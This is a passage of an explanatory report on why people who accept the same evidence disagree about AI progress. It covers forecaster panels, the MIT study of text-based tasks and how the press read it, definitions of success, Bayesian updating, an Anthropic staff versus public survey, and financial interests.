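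Mathematics surprised the panel even more. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is 4% a year, so the experts would have thought success by the end of 2026 quite unlikely.

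The two groups of forecasters have since moved closer together. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel raised its estimate of AI's likely importance by 2040, and its superforecasters raised theirs more than its experts did. The *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. In August 2026 they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

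## Why do observers who accept the same results still disagree?

Forecasters' dates have moved closer together, but people still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. This happened with the MIT study of ordinary text-based work, even though reporters and the researchers had the same ratings and hardly anyone disputed them.

### Three readings of one study

The first version of the study came out in spring 2026, with over 17,000 ratings of AI answers. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune, quoted by MIT News, described AI's advance as a "slow, rising flood — serious and accelerating". Mertens and colleagues estimate that frontier models' success rates rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year, which is the paper's closest measure of that advance. A rise of that size is serious, but the paper does not show that it is accelerating. The researchers fitted a constant rate of improvement, which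 matched the quarterly results reasonably well, and six quarters of data could hardly have revealed a change of pace.

Another Fortune writer, Tristan Bove, was much less impressed. The headline was that AI is usually "just 'minimally sufficient'", and Bove compared the models to a disenchanted intern. Bove's main number, 65%, is the share of tasks taking people three to four hours on which frontier models scored 7 or higher out of 9, but the article gives it as the share on which models "scored a 7". In the revised data for all 41 models, only about 10% of answers scored exactly 7. Another 23% scored 8, which means as good as an average worker's, and 27% scored 9, which means better. The share scoring exactly 7 was similar in the version that Bove read, at about 11% of answers to one-hour tasks.

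Bove also pointed out that the chance of scoring a 9 never exceeded 50%, but an average worker presumably would not produce better-than-average work most of the time either.

Other readers found the study reassuring. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) reported that AI is "not going to replace" workers "en masse". MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy called the gradual pattern "ultimately good news". Both used the projection that models will succeed at 80% to 95% of most text-based tasks by 2029, which could just as easily alarm people. The reassurance comes from the gradual pace and the years it would take to get close to 100%.

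The study measured the quality of single answers and has no data on hiring or layoffs, so it cannot show that AI will not replace workers en masse. Mertens and colleagues write that gradual change "is not inherently protective", though it may give workers more time to adjust. Axios also reported that models could complete about half of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025, but did not mention that these figures were for tasks that take three to four hours. In late 2025, the estimated success rate was about 79% on five-minute tasks and 60% on tasks that take 24 hours of work.

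### Disagreements about definitions

Some observers disagree about AI because they have different standards for what counts as doing the work. In the MIT study, the same answers have a success rate of 60% if the standard is "good enough to use" and 27% if it is "better than an average worker". The choice of standard affects time horizons even more. In early 2024, frontier models had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about three hours if a score of 7 counted as success, but on tasks of about nine minutes if success required an 8. This one-point change shortened the horizon by a factor of 20 because success in this study depends so little on task length.

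Both pass marks are reasonable. A score of 7 may be fine for an internal newsletter, while a client paying for a contract may expect a 9. Two people who disagree about whether AI can write contracts might agree completely if they used the same pass mark.

People also use "AI can do accounting" to mean either that AI can do an accountant's tasks or that it can do the accountant's job. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" side in the debate about AI and employment that expects AI to perform "the full depth and breadth" of white-collar tasks soon. Research that supports this side includes GDPval, but GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, so even a perfect score would leave most of an accountant's year untested.

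Even when AI takes over a task, the effect on workers depends on which task it is. *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026), by the director of the group behind the MIT study and a colleague, gives two examples from older technology. Satellite navigation reduced the expertise that taxi drivers needed, and their wages fell. Software took over proofreaders' routine checking, which left them with harder work, and their wages rose. Observers who agree on a definition of "job" could therefore still disagree in their forecasts of employment.

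### A disagreement about facts

Thompson warns that a two-thirds success rate "can hide two different realities". As with the two invoice models described earlier, one model may always fail on the same tasks while another fails unpredictably.

Researchers can find out which of these is true by running the same model on the same task many times. They can't tell from the MIT ratings, because for each assignment, raters compared answers from five models rather than repeated answers from one.

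Optimists may cite average performance while sceptics cite the worst cases. Bove mentions two reports that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for governments in Australia and Canada, both full of fabrications. Such failures can happen even when the average success rate is high, and neither the average nor these two examples show how often they happen. Even if both sides knew the rate, they might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values.

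Average success rates also differ between fields. In the first version of the MIT study, they were 47% for legal tasks and 73% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. A lawyer and a maintenance planner could each describe their own results accurately and still disagree about AI in general.

### Disagreements about forecasts

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios column, describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". The first half is about current ability and the second about its rate of change. In the MIT data, frontier models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70% in 15 months. One person may notice that nearly three answers in ten still need editing, and another that the share needing editing fell by a quarter. They don't disagree until one of them predicts what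 happens next. Mertens and colleagues, for example, think the pace may not last, partly because algorithmic progress shows signs of slowing.

Forecasts also depend on whether people think ability or adoption is the bottleneck. People who think the bottleneck is ability expect each better model to change employment soon after its release, while those who think it is adoption expect a long delay however high models score.

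Thompson supports the second view with an earlier MIT study of about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might perform. The tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23% of the wages that companies paid for all of them. A huge bread factory might save money with a camera system that checks ingredients for spoilage, but a corner bakery would never recover the cost of building one. Thompson acknowledges that language models are much cheaper to start using, so the 23% figure probably does not apply to office work, though paying people to review the output is still a cost.

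Evidence from Anthropic's workforce supports both views. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, so a company determined to adopt AI can do so quickly. But human attention became the bottleneck. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week.

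### How one result can move two people differently

Even when two people agree on the definitions and the data, they may reasonably change their minds by different amounts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben are considering whether AI agents will be able to complete at least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2028. Call this hypothesis H. They then learn that the top score has risen from 2.5% to 16% in less than a year, which is the evidence, E. In terms of odds, the rule is:

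P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

Ana initially gives H a 50% chance, and Ben gives it 10%. Both think a jump this large had a 60% chance if H is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Ana's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. Ben's go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%.

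Ben might also suspect that better testing caused much of the rise, since the agents had more time and more software in the later round. If he therefore puts the chance of such a jump when H is false at 40% instead of 20%, his likelihood ratio falls to 1.5.

| | Before | Likelihood ratio | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 3 | 75% | +25 points |
| Ben | 10% | 3 | 25% | +15 points |
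| Ben, if he suspects better testing | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | +4 points |

In the last case, Ana and Ben both accept the result, make no mistake in reasoning, and become more confident in H, but the gap between them grows from 40 points to 61.

If Ana and Ben agreed on how to interpret the evidence, more of it would bring their estimates closer. After five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, Ana would be at 99.6% and Ben at 96%. A well-designed experiment can also settle how to interpret the evidence. If the Center for AI Safety reran the 2025 agents with the new time limits and software and they still scored about 2.5%, Ben would have little reason to attribute the improvement to the testing changes. If they scored 10%, Ana would have to lower her estimate.

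### Who disagrees

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the US public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had very different expectations for 2030. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), says the groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees.

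| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only people with jobs, and the last row covers only members of the public who use AI at work.

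People's answers to the questions about their own work partly reflect differences in their jobs. A nurse and a programmer could have identical views of AI and give very different answers. Answers to the question about a Nobel-level discovery are better evidence of a difference in beliefs, because both groups are judging the same event.

Among both the public and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about how fast AI's abilities will grow, and much less about its present abilities or what automation does to employment. When the researchers entered each group's answers into an economic model, the public's median answer implied US economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the staff's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI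 saves accounted for the largest part of that gap.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that 73% of US experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The figures come from Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 2024, so they are rather old. They also measure hopes and fears about AI's effects rather than beliefs about its abilities. Someone may worry about AI because they expect it to be extremely capable. IWB Blog's *should we fear an ai induced jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans believe AI will make it harder to find work, and many of them presumably think it is good enough to compete with people.

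### Different models, tools and instructions

People may also disagree because they have used different versions of AI. *Why No One Can Agree About AI Progress Right Now*, a summary of an essay by Brian Heseung Kim, divides a user's experience into the model, the software that lets it act, and the user's skill in giving instructions. Kim thinks the software and the instructions are now changing faster than the models, in ways that most people never see. Someone who types a vague question into a chatbot and someone who directs a team of agents with access to the right files may reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

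There is good evidence that these differences affect results. One example is the gap between old and new models on Mercor's simplified accounting tasks. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This design rules out the possibility that better workers chose better tools, but the models and the company's priorities were changing at the same time.

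The evidence that tools explain the disagreement is weaker. If tools did explain it, people with different tools should disagree most about what AI can do today, yet Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about that. Staff did report much larger time savings, so heavy use may affect how useful people find AI, which may in turn affect their forecasts. But heavy use does not always make people more optimistic. In METR's survey of technical workers, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work.

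People who expect AI to be very powerful are more likely to join an AI company and to learn to use AI tools well. To separate cause from effect, researchers could give a randomly chosen group of sceptics the newest agents and a month of training, then compare their forecasts with those of sceptics who kept their usual tools.

### Financial and professional interests

Many people who interpret AI results gain from a particular interpretation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a "$1 trillion public company". According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November, less than four weeks after it published the survey of its staff. A Fortune headline that month put the average employee's expected wealth from the share sale at over $40 million. Staff who expect rapid progress are therefore also predicting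 that their own shares will do well.

However, the technology industry can benefit both when people think AI is powerful and when they think it is harmless to jobs. The Economist, quoted by IWB Blog, noted that AI bosses "have reason to talk up the disruptiveness of their products". That may impress investors, but it can also frighten workers and politicians. In May, Wham (2026) used the MIT study to calm such fears in *New Research Shows AI Can Complement Workers, Boost Wages, and Expand Opportunity*, an article on a website run by a trade association for technology companies.

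Data vendors such as Mercor and Surge AI do best when AI developers believe that models have serious weaknesses that more training data would fix. The critics Narayanan and Kapoor publish a newsletter named after their thesis, and the *AI 2027* team is best known for its scenario, so both would lose some standing if events clearly proved them wrong. Universities benefit from striking results. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced that a study by Mertens and colleagues had overturned earlier work by METR, although Mertens and colleagues suspect that the two groups got different results largely because they studied different kinds of task.

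These interests clearly exist, but it is hard to show that they changed anyone's conclusions. The survey cannot show whether Anthropic's staff expect rapid progress because they own shares, or joined the company because they already expected it.

An interest is a reason to check a finding, but it does not show that the finding is wrong. Its main effect is to make selective reporting more likely, and Bayes' rule can show how much that matters. Suppose a good model has an 80% chance of getting an impressive score on a certain kind of test, and a mediocre model has a 20% chance. An impressive score then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the model being good. Now suppose the developer quietly runs three independent tests of this kind and publishes only the best result:

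- A good model produces at least one impressive score 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³).
- A mediocre model does so 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

The likelihood ratio falls to about 2, so the published score is weaker evidence but still useful. If the developer ran 20 tests, even a mediocre model would produce at least one impressive score 99% of the time, and publishing it would give readers almost no information. Readers therefore need to know how many results the developer left out. Developers can show this by announcing their tests in advance or by letting outsiders run them.

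A study can also be harder to dismiss when its funders have different interests. The MIT research was funded partly by a technology company and partly by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on the dangers of AI. Results that go against the publisher's interest deserve extra weight, because a publisher who was hiding bad news would have left them out. For example, OpenAI's first GDPval results ranked an Anthropic model above OpenAI's own, and the *AI 2027* team concluded that progress in 2025 had been slower than it had predicted.
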